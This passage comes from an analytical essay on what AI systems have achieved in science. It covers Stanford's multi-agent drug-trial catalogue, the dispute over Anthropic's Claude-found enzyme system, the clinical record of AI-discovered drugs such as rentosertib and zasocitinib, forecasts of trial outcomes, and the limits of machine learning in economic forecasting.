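*The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system that Zou's group built next. Its agents are organised like the staff of a drug company, with a chief scientific officer agent that divides the work among specialist agents. More than 37,000 agents read the records of 55,984 clinical trials, sorted the outcomes, and linked each drug's target to data on where in the body the target's gene is active. *Science* published the work in September. Business Today reports that the cataloguing took less than a week, and that the Stanford researchers think it could have taken people years.

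Zhang and colleagues found that drugs that target genes active mainly in particular cell types were 40% more likely than other drugs to advance from phase 1 to phase 2 trials and 48% more likely to reach the market. These drugs also had 32% lower rates of adverse events.

A higher success rate in past trials does not show that choosing cell-specific targets makes drugs more likely to succeed. Suppose, for example, that 20% of drugs for blood diseases and 5% of drugs for brain diseases succeed, whatever their targets. Suppose also that 80 of 100 blood drugs and 20 of 100 brain drugs have cell-specific targets. Then 17 of the 100 drugs with specific targets succeed (16 for blood and one for the brain), compared with 8 of the other 100, even though specificity has no effect.

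Business Today reports that the pattern appeared across cancer and diseases of the brain, heart, kidney and lung, which counts against that explanation. But other explanations remain, such as the type of drug. Antibody drugs succeed more often than ordinary pills and can only reach targets on the surface of cells or between them, and those targets may also be more cell-specific. The more features a system examines, the more of them will match success by chance. The link with side effects is easier to believe, since a drug that acts on fewer kinds of cell has fewer ways to do harm. A proper test would record predictions for drugs now entering trials and compare them with the results.

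The idea was not entirely new either. Dann and colleagues had reported in *Single-cell RNA sequencing of human tissue supports successful drug targets* (2024) that drugs were more likely to advance from phase 1 to phase 2 if their targets were active in particular cell types of the relevant tissue. The agents' main contribution may be the catalogue, which few people would have had the patience to build. Ordinary statistics can find the pattern once the catalogue exists.

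The agents evaluated a protein called B7-H3 as a target in lung cancer and proposed an antibody-drug conjugate, an antibody that carries a toxic drug to the cells it binds. According to Business Today, the agents used only information from before January 2025. It also reports that a drug company independently developed the same broad strategy in August 2025, that US regulators then designated its drug a "breakthrough therapy", and that the Stanford team called this independent validation.

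That description fits ifinatamab deruxtecan, from Daiichi Sankyo and Merck, which received the designation for a form of lung cancer in August 2025. But the drug had been in human trials since 2019, and its makers had presented results in lung cancer by 2023. Another company's B7-H3 conjugate had received the same designation in August 2024. So the idea was already public before the agents' cut-off. Zhang and colleagues' summary mentions "differentiation opportunities", which suggests that the agents were comparing their proposal with existing drugs. The designation supports the target, but gives little evidence on whether the agents could have found it first. A stronger test would be to have the agents rank targets that nobody was pursuing at the cut-off, then count how many later succeeded.

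The agents also suggested why an abandoned trial in ulcerative colitis had failed, and which patients a new trial should enrol. Only such a trial could show whether these suggestions were right. The Stanford team plans to test some of the system's other targets in the laboratory.

### The disputed enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that Claude seemed to have made much more independently. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching public databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and narrowed them to 3,500 candidates, then to 20.

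One agent found a row of evenly spaced repeats beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, and the agent reported it. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, explains that biologists already knew about the enzyme, so Anthropic's claim is based on the repeats and a neighbouring protein of unknown function.

Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into bacteria, which made small RNA molecules from them. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs, or that the system can edit genes.

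Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and in 2023 a company he had advised filed for a patent that covered them. His group had found the associated RNA genes more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but had published nothing on them. Mestre had also given Claude drafts of his dissertation and a paper about the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew of the system.

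Mestre thinks his material may have reached Claude through training, or Anthropic's scientists may have known more and guided the search more closely than the announcement suggests. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he finds the second explanation more plausible but says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations, its biologists cannot see them, and it knows of no earlier publication describing the system.

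The system seems to have been known to the specialists but not yet described in the published literature. It is still unclear how independently Claude found it. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and have not published their exact prompts, and four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Releasing the prompts and the agents' records would show how much the scientists steered the search. Someone could also repeat the search with another company's model that had never received Mestre's drafts. If that model flagged the same repeats, there would be less reason to suspect that Claude had learned of them from him.

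A simpler search might also have worked, since biologists have used software to find CRISPR repeats for almost twenty years. But Mestre says these RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence, so ordinary software may miss them. Running that software on the same 200,000 genes would test this and take little computing.

### Knowledge that never reaches a paper

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that current agents are useful assistants, but that greater scale and better tools will not make them independent scientists. They make an exception for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in seconds. In the natural sciences, they think the problems begin with the models' training data.

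Laboratory scientists have never written down much of what they know, and may be unable to, such as which published recipe needs an extra adjustment or which curve looks too clean to be true. Failures are also missing from the literature, because journals prefer positive results and researchers often don't write up the rest. A model trained on every paper may therefore recommend a material that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned without publishing the result.

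Ding describes an experiment in which a model was trained on old laboratory records, including failed reactions. The conditions it recommended for making crystals worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that people had chosen. This shows the value of the records as a whole, but measuring how much the failures contributed would require a second model trained only on the successes.

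The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference on the main outcome between those who had help from mid-2025 AI models and those who did not. This fits the view that written advice is a poor substitute for practice. But the trial may have missed a modest benefit, and newer models might help more.

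Bisht and colleagues also worry that AI systems produce ideas that are too similar, because developers train them to give answers that people approve of. They asked 12 models from four companies to propose new hypotheses based on about 100 papers in materials science and biology. On a scale where 1 means identical, the materials hypotheses had an average similarity of 0.72 when they came from the same model and 0.64 when they came from different companies' models. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6. But hypotheses about the same paper are bound to overlap, so ten scientists would have to do the same exercise to show whether the models are less varied than people.

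The last argument from Bisht and colleagues is that AI agents seldom revise their beliefs. They cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The underlying model's ability explained 41.4% of the differences in success, while the software around it explained 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues take this as a sign that better software won't fix the problem. But it also suggests that better models might, which weakens their claim that scale is not enough.

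The laboratory cases support the view that AI systems rely on people to choose problems, since people picked the disease, virus, protein or type of enzyme every time. The cases fit less well with the idea that agents can't learn from failure. Robin changed its proposals after the first batch of drugs was tested, and GPT-5 received thousands of disappointing results that no journal would have published. Where robots can run tests cheaply, an AI system can build up its own record of failures, but this doesn't help where tests are slow or with skills that no instrument records.

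Bisht and colleagues expect models to dismiss results that contradict the consensus. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a crystal pattern that theory ruled out and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2011. But other scientists also dismissed the pattern for several years. If the agent that flagged the odd repeats did so without a hint, it did the opposite of what Bisht and colleagues predict. However, an unexplained pattern is easier to accept than one that contradicts a theory.

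They also propose a public register in which AI systems would have to record each hypothesis before anyone tests it. This would preserve the failures and help show how often the systems' suggestions succeed, which the published cases don't reveal. Google, FutureHouse and Stanford each chose which projects to report, and nobody outside knows how many other suggestions failed. One good drug candidate from three projects would be remarkable, but one from three hundred might be no better than a specialist's guesses.

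## The clinical record of drugs found or designed with AI

Clinical trials are a fairer record of what AI has achieved than the laboratory projects that companies choose to publish, because public registries list the trials and make failures harder to hide. So far, AI seems to have shortened the work before trials, and one drug made partly with machine learning is close to approval. There is no good evidence yet that drugs made with AI are more likely to work in patients than other drugs.

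### What a drug has to pass

Companies test new drugs in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic* (2026) gives these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Phase | People | Main question | Usual length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
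| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe in a larger group? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the three shares gives about 6%. Estimates of the share of drugs that win approval are higher, from 7.9% in *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* to around 12% in a Reuters article on KSL. The clinical stage takes a median of 8.3 years, partly because companies need time between phases to analyse results, raise money and plan the next trial.

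Phase 1 mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether people tolerate it and how long it stays in the blood. Phase 2 is usually the first real test of the idea behind the drug, for example that blocking a certain protein will slow a certain disease. AI that improves the design of molecules but not the understanding of disease would therefore improve results in phase 1 much more than in phase 2.

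### A disputed label

A company might use AI to choose a drug's target (the molecule in the body that the drug acts on), to design the drug, or to predict how it will behave. There is no agreed standard for how much of this work AI must do for a drug to count as "AI-discovered", and the FDA's approval records don't show whether a company used AI.

The label "driven by generative AI" is loose, which makes it easy to credit AI with the successes and leave out the failures. For example, Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had begun the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. But according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), Generate Biomedicines had begun a phase 3 trial of GB-0895, an asthma antibody, nine months earlier. Generate says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body. Insilico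 was first only if improving an antibody this way doesn't count as generative AI driving the drug.

### Rentosertib

Insilico's rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has the strongest claim to being called AI-discovered, because software helped choose its target as well as design the molecule. The disease gradually scars the lungs, and untreated patients live for a median of two to three years. The two main approved drugs slow the disease but do not restore lost lung function.

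*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found the inhibitor. A program called PandaOmics ranked possible targets using measurements of patients' tissue, maps of how genes and proteins affect one another, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. People narrowed the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that chemists know how to block, and to targets that were new for the disease. The enzyme TNIK ranked first among these.

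PandaOmics's developers tested it by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies would take up later. This measures how well it predicts the industry's interests. Because most of the industry's drugs fail, a good result is only weak evidence that the targets will work.

Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that connects TNIK to several of the processes that drive fibrosis, although Zuojun Xu, who leads the phase 3 trial, says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Other researchers had also already made molecules that block TNIK. The new step was to propose it as a target for this disease.

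A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK whose shape laboratories had already measured. Chemists made and tested a selection. The first molecules that bound well broke down too quickly in liver tests and barely dissolved, so Insilico had to improve them. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to having a molecule ready for the last tests before human trials. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, puts the usual time at three to four years.

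The main evidence that rentosertib works comes from a phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China, which Nature Medicine published in 2025. For 12 weeks, 17 patients took a placebo and three groups of 18 took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The researchers measured how much air patients could force out after a full breath. Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, gives these average changes:

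- The group on 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 ml, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 ml.
- The placebo group lost 20.3 ml, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml.

The groups differed by 119 ml. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a 95% interval for that difference of about −11 to 248 ml, so the drug might have a large benefit or none. The measurements were also noisy. Two patients' readings changed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of treatment, and a 600 ml error in one patient would shift the average of a group of 18 by 33 ml.

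The dose with the best lung results also had the most serious side effects. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports serious adverse events in seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. In groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

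The phase 3 trial should settle whether the benefit is real. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, treat them for 52 weeks, and compare how fast the two groups lose lung capacity. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial if all goes well.

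The last patient in the phase 2a trial finished in August 2024, and the first patient in phase 3 took the drug 25 months later. Insilico had saved about that much time by finding the molecule quickly.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, is much closer to approval and has much better evidence behind it. It blocks an enzyme called TYK2, which helps drive the inflammation. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns it, tested it in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. These are the shares of patients with clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks:

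| Treatment | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | 71% | 69% |
| Apremilast, an older pill | 32% | 30% |
| Placebo | 11% | 13% |

Differences this large in trials of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance. In a trial against Sotyktu, a rival pill that blocks the same enzyme, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. European regulators are also reviewing the drug.

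BioSpace's headline on that trial, *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, gives AI more credit than the drug's developers do. Andy Plump, Takeda's head of research, told Reuters that human genetics had pointed to TYK2 and that machine learning helped to "polish" the pill's structure. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib and sold it to Takeda, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus's head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

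Nobody has published a figure for how much machine learning contributed to zasocitinib, but it was not used to find the target. If the FDA approves the drug, that will be good evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule for a known target, but very little evidence about whether AI can work out which of a cell's many interactions cause a disease.

### Drugs that failed

IntuitionLabs lists several drugs that companies abandoned or that missed their goals:

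| Drug and company | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Entered trials in 2020 after less than a year of early research; dropped after phase 1 |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Safe in a trial of 91 adults, but did not do enough for itching or inflammation |
| EXS21546, Exscientia | Cancer | Stopped in 2023 because Exscientia doubted that any dose would do enough good without too much harm |
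| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Missed its goal; a blood marker of nerve damage rose when it should have fallen |
| REC-994, Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo, but Recursion dropped it in 2025 |
| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | Leukaemia | Stopped in phase 1 after two deaths related to the treatment |

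The failures of BEN-2293 and VRG50635 matter most for the claim that AI can follow complex systems better than people, because neither drug had the expected effect on the disease. Bilodeau (2026) says in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge used AI to identify VRG50635. DSP-1181 is harder to interpret because it appeared safe, and *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* points out that companies also drop drugs because of competition or a change in strategy.

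Zasocitinib and SGR-2921 were both discovered using Schrödinger's physics-based simulations, so anyone who counts the first as a success for AI should probably count the second as a failure. Rentosertib's encouraging phase 2 result may not hold up, since REC-994 also had one and was later discontinued.

Singh quotes Brendan Frey, the founder of the AI drug company Deep Genomics, as saying "we've just seen failure after failure". But around nine in ten of all drugs that enter trials fail, so a group of ordinary drug companies could produce a similar list of failures. Finding out whether AI helps requires counting the successes as well.

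### Success rates so far

Jayatunga and colleagues published the best-known count in 2024, and the consultancy BCG presented it in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, by Meier, Markey and van Langen. Jayatunga's team found that 75 drugs and vaccines from companies built around AI had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 with phase 1 results had succeeded (about 87%), as had four of the ten with phase 2 results (40%).

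How impressive the phase 1 rate looks depends on the comparison. If each drug had the 70% chance of success in the FDA's figures, 21 or more out of 24 would still succeed about 4% of the time. Some reviews use historical rates as low as 40% instead, which makes the improvement look much larger. The phase 2 sample is too small to show much. Four successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so AI could have doubled the usual rate or more than halved it.

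The choice of drugs could also explain the good phase 1 results. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The sample also included both new molecules and old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use, and old drugs have usually already passed a safety trial. A fairer comparison would match each AI drug with an ordinary one of the same type, for the same disease, with an equally novel target.

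A newer count, presented at a cancer conference in 2026, found 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies. Sixty had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. IntuitionLabs doesn't report how many drugs succeeded in each phase, so the count can't be used to update the success rates. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, put the chance of approval for AI-assisted drugs at roughly the usual 8–12%. This can only be an estimate because no drug widely accepted as AI-discovered has yet won FDA approval.

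### Two ways to go faster

AI could get more drugs to patients by speeding up early discovery or by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. Suppose a drug normally takes four years of early discovery and eight years of trials, and 12% of the drugs that enter trials win approval. The table shows what would happen if AI cut two years from early discovery, or if it instead doubled the odds of approval:

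| | Years to approval | Drugs tested in people per approval | Approvals per 100 drugs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 | 8.3 | 12 |
| Early discovery two years shorter | 10 | 8.3 | 12 |
| Approval odds of 24% | 12 | 4.2 | 24 |

Faster discovery brings each drug to patients two years sooner, a speed-up of only 1.2 times, consistent with Amdahl's law. The number of approvals a year stays the same unless companies use the saved time to start more programmes, which would then need more trials. Better odds of success double the share of drugs entering trials that win approval, but don't make the trials any faster. The cost of trials per approved drug would fall by less than half, because a successful drug must go through all three phases, while many failures stop early.

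Better odds of approval would have to come mainly from phases 2 and 3. If the other rates stayed the same, raising the phase 1 pass rate from 70% to 87% would increase approvals by about a quarter, while doubling the phase 2 rate from 33% to 66% would double approvals. However, a company can improve its odds by copying a rival's proven target, which adds little to the understanding of disease.

### Better models or more compounds

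Scannell and Bosley's work on laboratory models suggests how AI might improve the odds. The earlier calculation, in which a company picks the candidate that scores best in a laboratory model, can also compare the gain from more candidates with the gain from a better model:

| Candidates | Correlation with patients | How much better the chosen drug is than a typical candidate, in standard deviations |
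|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2.01 |

Raising the correlation between a model's ratings of compounds and their true quality from 0.5 to 0.8 helps more than testing a hundred times as many compounds. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before, because exceptionally good candidates are rare. At a correlation of 0.5, a company also gets only half the gain it would get with a perfect model. An AI system that proposes thousands of extra molecules will therefore help only a little if the company still has to judge them with a poor model.

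McKinsey reports that investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion. It says the spending is concentrated on areas where the technology works best, such as molecule design, rather than on bottlenecks such as proving that a drug works.

Pulmonary fibrosis shows why it matters how well animal models predict a drug's effects in people. Rentosertib reduced scarring in mice and rats before its trials, but several other drugs for the disease have failed in late trials over the past decade. Insilico could shorten the search for a molecule, but it still needs a year of data from each patient in phase 3 to find out whether the animal results hold in people.

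### Simulating a trial before running it

Some companies are trying to build a more predictive model by simulating patients. QuantHealth, based in Tel Aviv, uses AI and data from real patients to predict how individuals will respond, and has published simulations of trials in ulcerative colitis and high cholesterol. Insilico Medicine also has a program for predicting trial results, according to its *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). Stanford's virtual biotech searched its catalogue of old trials for features of a drug's target that are associated with success.

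BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, has made the most public forecasts. It says it uses DNA data to simulate people who would qualify for a trial, then gives them a model of the drug. In July 2026 it sent Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials whose results were not yet known. By 7 October, KSL reports, five of six had been right:

| Drug | BioinvestGPT's forecast | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
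| Del-desiran, for a muscular dystrophy | Insignificant benefit | Yes |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Wainua, for heart disease | Weak benefit | Yes |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease | Failure | Yes |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Pelacarsen, for heart disease | Success | No |

The del-desiran forecast is the most impressive because it went against expectations. Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year, and the company's shares fell 11% when the trial failed. Forecasting the results was also much better than explaining them afterwards.

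Six forecasts are still too few to show much skill. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six right 11% of the time, and if ten companies tossed coins, there would be a 69% chance that at least one did this well. A more demanding baseline is to predict that every drug will fail. If Wainua's weak benefit counts as a failure, that rule would have got four of the six right, compared with BioinvestGPT's five.

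BioinvestGPT also chose which forecasts to send. Reuters says it has made predictions for a wide range of trials, so its record on the others could be better or worse. An informed investor might have guessed some of these results from earlier trials of the same drugs. And people could disagree about which results would prove a forecast of "weak benefit" wrong.

It has also predicted that four trials due to report by the end of 2026 will fail: two phase 3 trials of Biogen's litifilimab in lupus, and phase 2 trials of zasocitinib in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. Diana Gallagher of Biogen points out that regulators have approved only two drugs of litifilimab's general type for lupus, so AI trained on past results may be prone to predict failure. Since most drugs fail in these phases, four correct forecasts of failure would add little evidence of skill.

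The science also gives reason for doubt, because AI still struggles to beat simple averages at predicting the effect of switching off a gene in one kind of cell, and a patient has many kinds of cell that affect one another. Lovetrue, the co-founder of BioinvestGPT, says its pelacarsen forecast failed because "we got the mechanism wrong" by leaving out inherited differences in the size of the particle the drug acts on. This explanation is plausible, but the company found it only after the trial.

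For a proper test, forecasters would have to publish a probability for every trial due in a given period, and someone else would have to choose the trials. Distinguishing a forecaster who is right 83% of the time from a rule that is right 70% of the time would require results from nearly 90 trials.

If a forecaster were that accurate, the benefit could be large. Suppose 12 of every 100 drugs would work, and a forecaster correctly identifies 83% of the good drugs and 83% of the bad ones. A company that tested only the drugs with a favourable forecast would run 25 programmes instead of 100, and about 40% of them would succeed, but it would also reject two of the 12 good drugs. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth expects that within about three years it will no longer be ethical to put patients through a trial that will probably fail. But if companies stop running those trials, they will not find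 out which rejected drugs would have worked, and forecasters will lose the results they need to correct their mistakes.

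## The record of forecasting economies and individual lives

People, unlike drugs, may react to a forecast or a new policy, which is one of several reasons economies are harder to model than the weather. Professional economists rarely see a recession coming a year ahead, and machine learning has only slightly improved on simple economic forecasts in the strictest tests. Individual lives are no easier to predict. Even with thousands of facts about each family, 160 teams could barely beat a model that used four.

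### Why economies resist modelling

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship found under one policy may disappear under another, because people adapt. Suppose that prices usually rise by 2% a year and workers ask for 2% raises. Occasionally prices rise by 5%, so labour becomes cheap relative to what firms sell, firms hire more people, and unemployment falls by one point. A model fitted to this record, even a neural network, would predict that three points of extra inflation lower unemployment by one point. But if the government then aims for 5% inflation every year, workers will start asking for 5% raises, and hiring will return to normal while inflation stays at 5%.

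The Lucas critique matters most for predictions about new policies, but Hayek's argument applies to ordinary forecasts as well. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, he pointed out that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and never reaches a statistician. One of his examples is a shipper who knows which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty. Some of this knowledge is hard to put into words, such as a shopkeeper's sense of which customers will pay their debts. Prices convey part of this scattered knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less without needing to know why.

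An AI that could read every invoice and delivery record would collect far more of this knowledge than any planner in Hayek's day, but it couldn't collect decisions that people haven't made yet. For example, a family may not know what it would give up to pay a fifth more in rent until the rent rises.

Institutions change too. Austria had its own currency until it adopted the euro in 1999, so a model fitted to data from earlier decades is based partly on an exchange rate that no longer exists.

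Economic forecasters also have little data. Quarterly figures for US output begin in 1947, which gives 318 observations up to the middle of 2026. A model with 25 variables and an interaction between every two of them has 326 numbers to estimate: 300 for the pairs, 25 for the variables on their own, and a constant. Neighbouring quarters also resemble each other, so the 318 observations contain less information than 318 independent ones would, and they include only a dozen recessions.

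Monthly data help, but they still provide too few observations. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, used 130 monthly series covering 64 years, or 768 months. The largest neural network they considered has two layers of eight units, which is tiny by current standards, yet it has 1,129 adjustable numbers. A model with more adjustable numbers than observations can fit past data almost perfectly by memorising random variation, so researchers have to constrain it.

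### Recessions that forecasters missed

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts of yearly growth with what happened in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions and 1,153 other years. This is how the average private-sector forecast did:

| When forecasters made the forecast | Recessions predicted, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
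|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

Even in October of the recession year, the forecasters still expected growth in 35 cases. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about as badly, predicting six of the recessions by the April before. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports a separate count by the economist Andrew Brigden, who found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

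The figure of five out of 153 makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they are. If a forecaster sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 3% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%, her average forecast is growth of 1.2%. So a sensible forecaster will seldom publish a negative number that early. But she should still lower her forecast when the risk is high, yet the forecasts made in the April before a recession were about the same as in any other year. They began to fall around the middle of that year, but too slowly.

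An and colleagues suggest two kinds of explanation for why forecasters miss recessions. Forecasters may lack information, because data arrive late, models are poor, or the events that cause recessions are themselves unpredictable. Or they may lack incentives, since a forecaster who wrongly predicts a recession may lose more reputation than she would gain by being right. An and colleagues lean towards the first, partly because forecasters miss booms as well. Leaving out the recessions that followed currency or debt crises made little difference, so sudden crises don't explain the failure.

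If reputation were the main problem, computer models should already be well ahead, because they have none to lose.

### Whether nonlinear models do better

If economies are hard to predict because people can't follow the interactions, a program that searches for interactions should forecast better than one that just adds up separate effects. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* They started with two standard linear models, one that predicted a series from its own past and another that also used a few indices summarising many economic series. They then added the features of machine learning one at a time, including nonlinearity, to see which improved the forecasts.

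Researchers forecast US industrial production, unemployment, inflation, housing starts and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, from one month to two years ahead. The forecasts covered 1980 to 2017, and each used models fitted only to earlier months. Nonlinearity improved the forecasts more than any other model feature, in the best cases explaining an extra 23% of the variation in the variable being forecast. It helped most at long horizons, and when uncertainty was high, credit was tight or a housing bubble was bursting. Compared with a simple model based on the series' own past, one nonlinear method cut the typical error for industrial production two years ahead by 11%, and another cut the error for inflation by more than 20%.

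This is the best evidence that economies contain interactions that ordinary models miss. But the United States had only five recessions and one nationwide housing crash in those years, so the finding about periods of stress is based on very few episodes. The gain from nonlinearity was also smaller when the researchers repeated the exercise with Canadian data.

Chi and colleagues found almost no gain from using a neural network instead of a linear version of the same model to forecast US unemployment. Both models forecast the change one month ahead, along with the range of likely outcomes. The researchers chose the settings using forecasts for 1980 to 1999 and tested them on later years. When both models were restrained to a similar degree, the network's central forecast had an error 6% lower than a constant forecast's, compared with 7% for the linear model. Both improved much more on the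 constant forecast when estimating the level that unemployment had only a 5% chance of exceeding, where the network cut the error by 29% and the linear model by 28%. Without restraint, the network's central forecast was 50% worse than the constant one, and the linear model's was 13% worse.

The two studies may both be right, since Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found the smallest gains at short horizons. But when forecasting a year ahead, researchers also have the fewest independent outcomes to check whether an interaction is real.

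### Large pretrained models

One way around short records is to learn from other data. Time-series foundation models are networks that developers train on huge collections of series from many fields, so that they can forecast a new series without further fitting. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, tested two of these, Chronos-2 and Moirai2-Small, against a model of their own and two standard economic models. The baseline predicted each series from its latest value alone. Across 123 monthly US series between 1999 and 2024, the median change in error relative to the baseline was:

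| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression (standard) | −0.9% | +1.7% | +2.9% |
| Dynamic factor model (standard) | −2.1% | +0.4% | +0.7% |
| Moirai2-Small | −1.7% | 0.0% | +0.3% |
| Chronos-2 | −2.3% | −0.7% | −0.4% |
| MACROCAST | −2.9% | −1.3% | −0.5% |

MACROCAST beat the baseline in about 80% of the combinations of series and horizon, so the improvement is probably real, but it is tiny. In forecasts a year ahead, it would reduce an error of one percentage point to 0.995 points.

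Averages over all months could hide larger gains in a crisis. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Chronos-2 outperformed a standard model by the most during crises. They also cite a model from the Bank for International Settlements that correctly predicted that the 2021 inflation surge would last. Their own test left out forecasts for the first half of 2020, when the pandemic began, so it doesn't show how accurate MACROCAST would have been during the largest shock of the period.

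### Remembering the past instead of predicting it

Many impressive results of this kind have the same weakness: the model's training data may have included the answer. A language model asked today to forecast inflation as of January 2021 has been trained on thousands of articles about what happened next, and telling it to ignore them doesn't undo that training.

A model can appear to forecast well if it has memorized even a small share of the outcomes it is tested on. If it has memorized one outcome in five and guesses the rest at random, it will be right about the direction of a share price 60% of the time. On next month's prices, which it cannot have memorized, its accuracy would fall to about 50%.

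Carriero and colleagues describe a second leak that is easier to overlook. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of output within weeks of the end of a quarter and revise it for years. The revisions average more than one percentage point at an annual rate, so a model trained on the final figures has learned from numbers that no forecaster had at the time. To avoid both leaks, Carriero and colleagues first trained MACROCAST on about ten million artificial series, then adapted it separately for each month's forecasts using only figures that were public that month. This was practical because the model has only a million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, and each adaptation takes nine minutes.

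Researchers can't retrain a large language model every month, so they have to look for signs that it has memorised the outcomes they ask it to forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) distinguishes whether a model has memorised an outcome from whether that memory affects its forecast. A test for memory alone isn't enough, because a model could have memorised how a share moved without using this when it reads a headline about the company.

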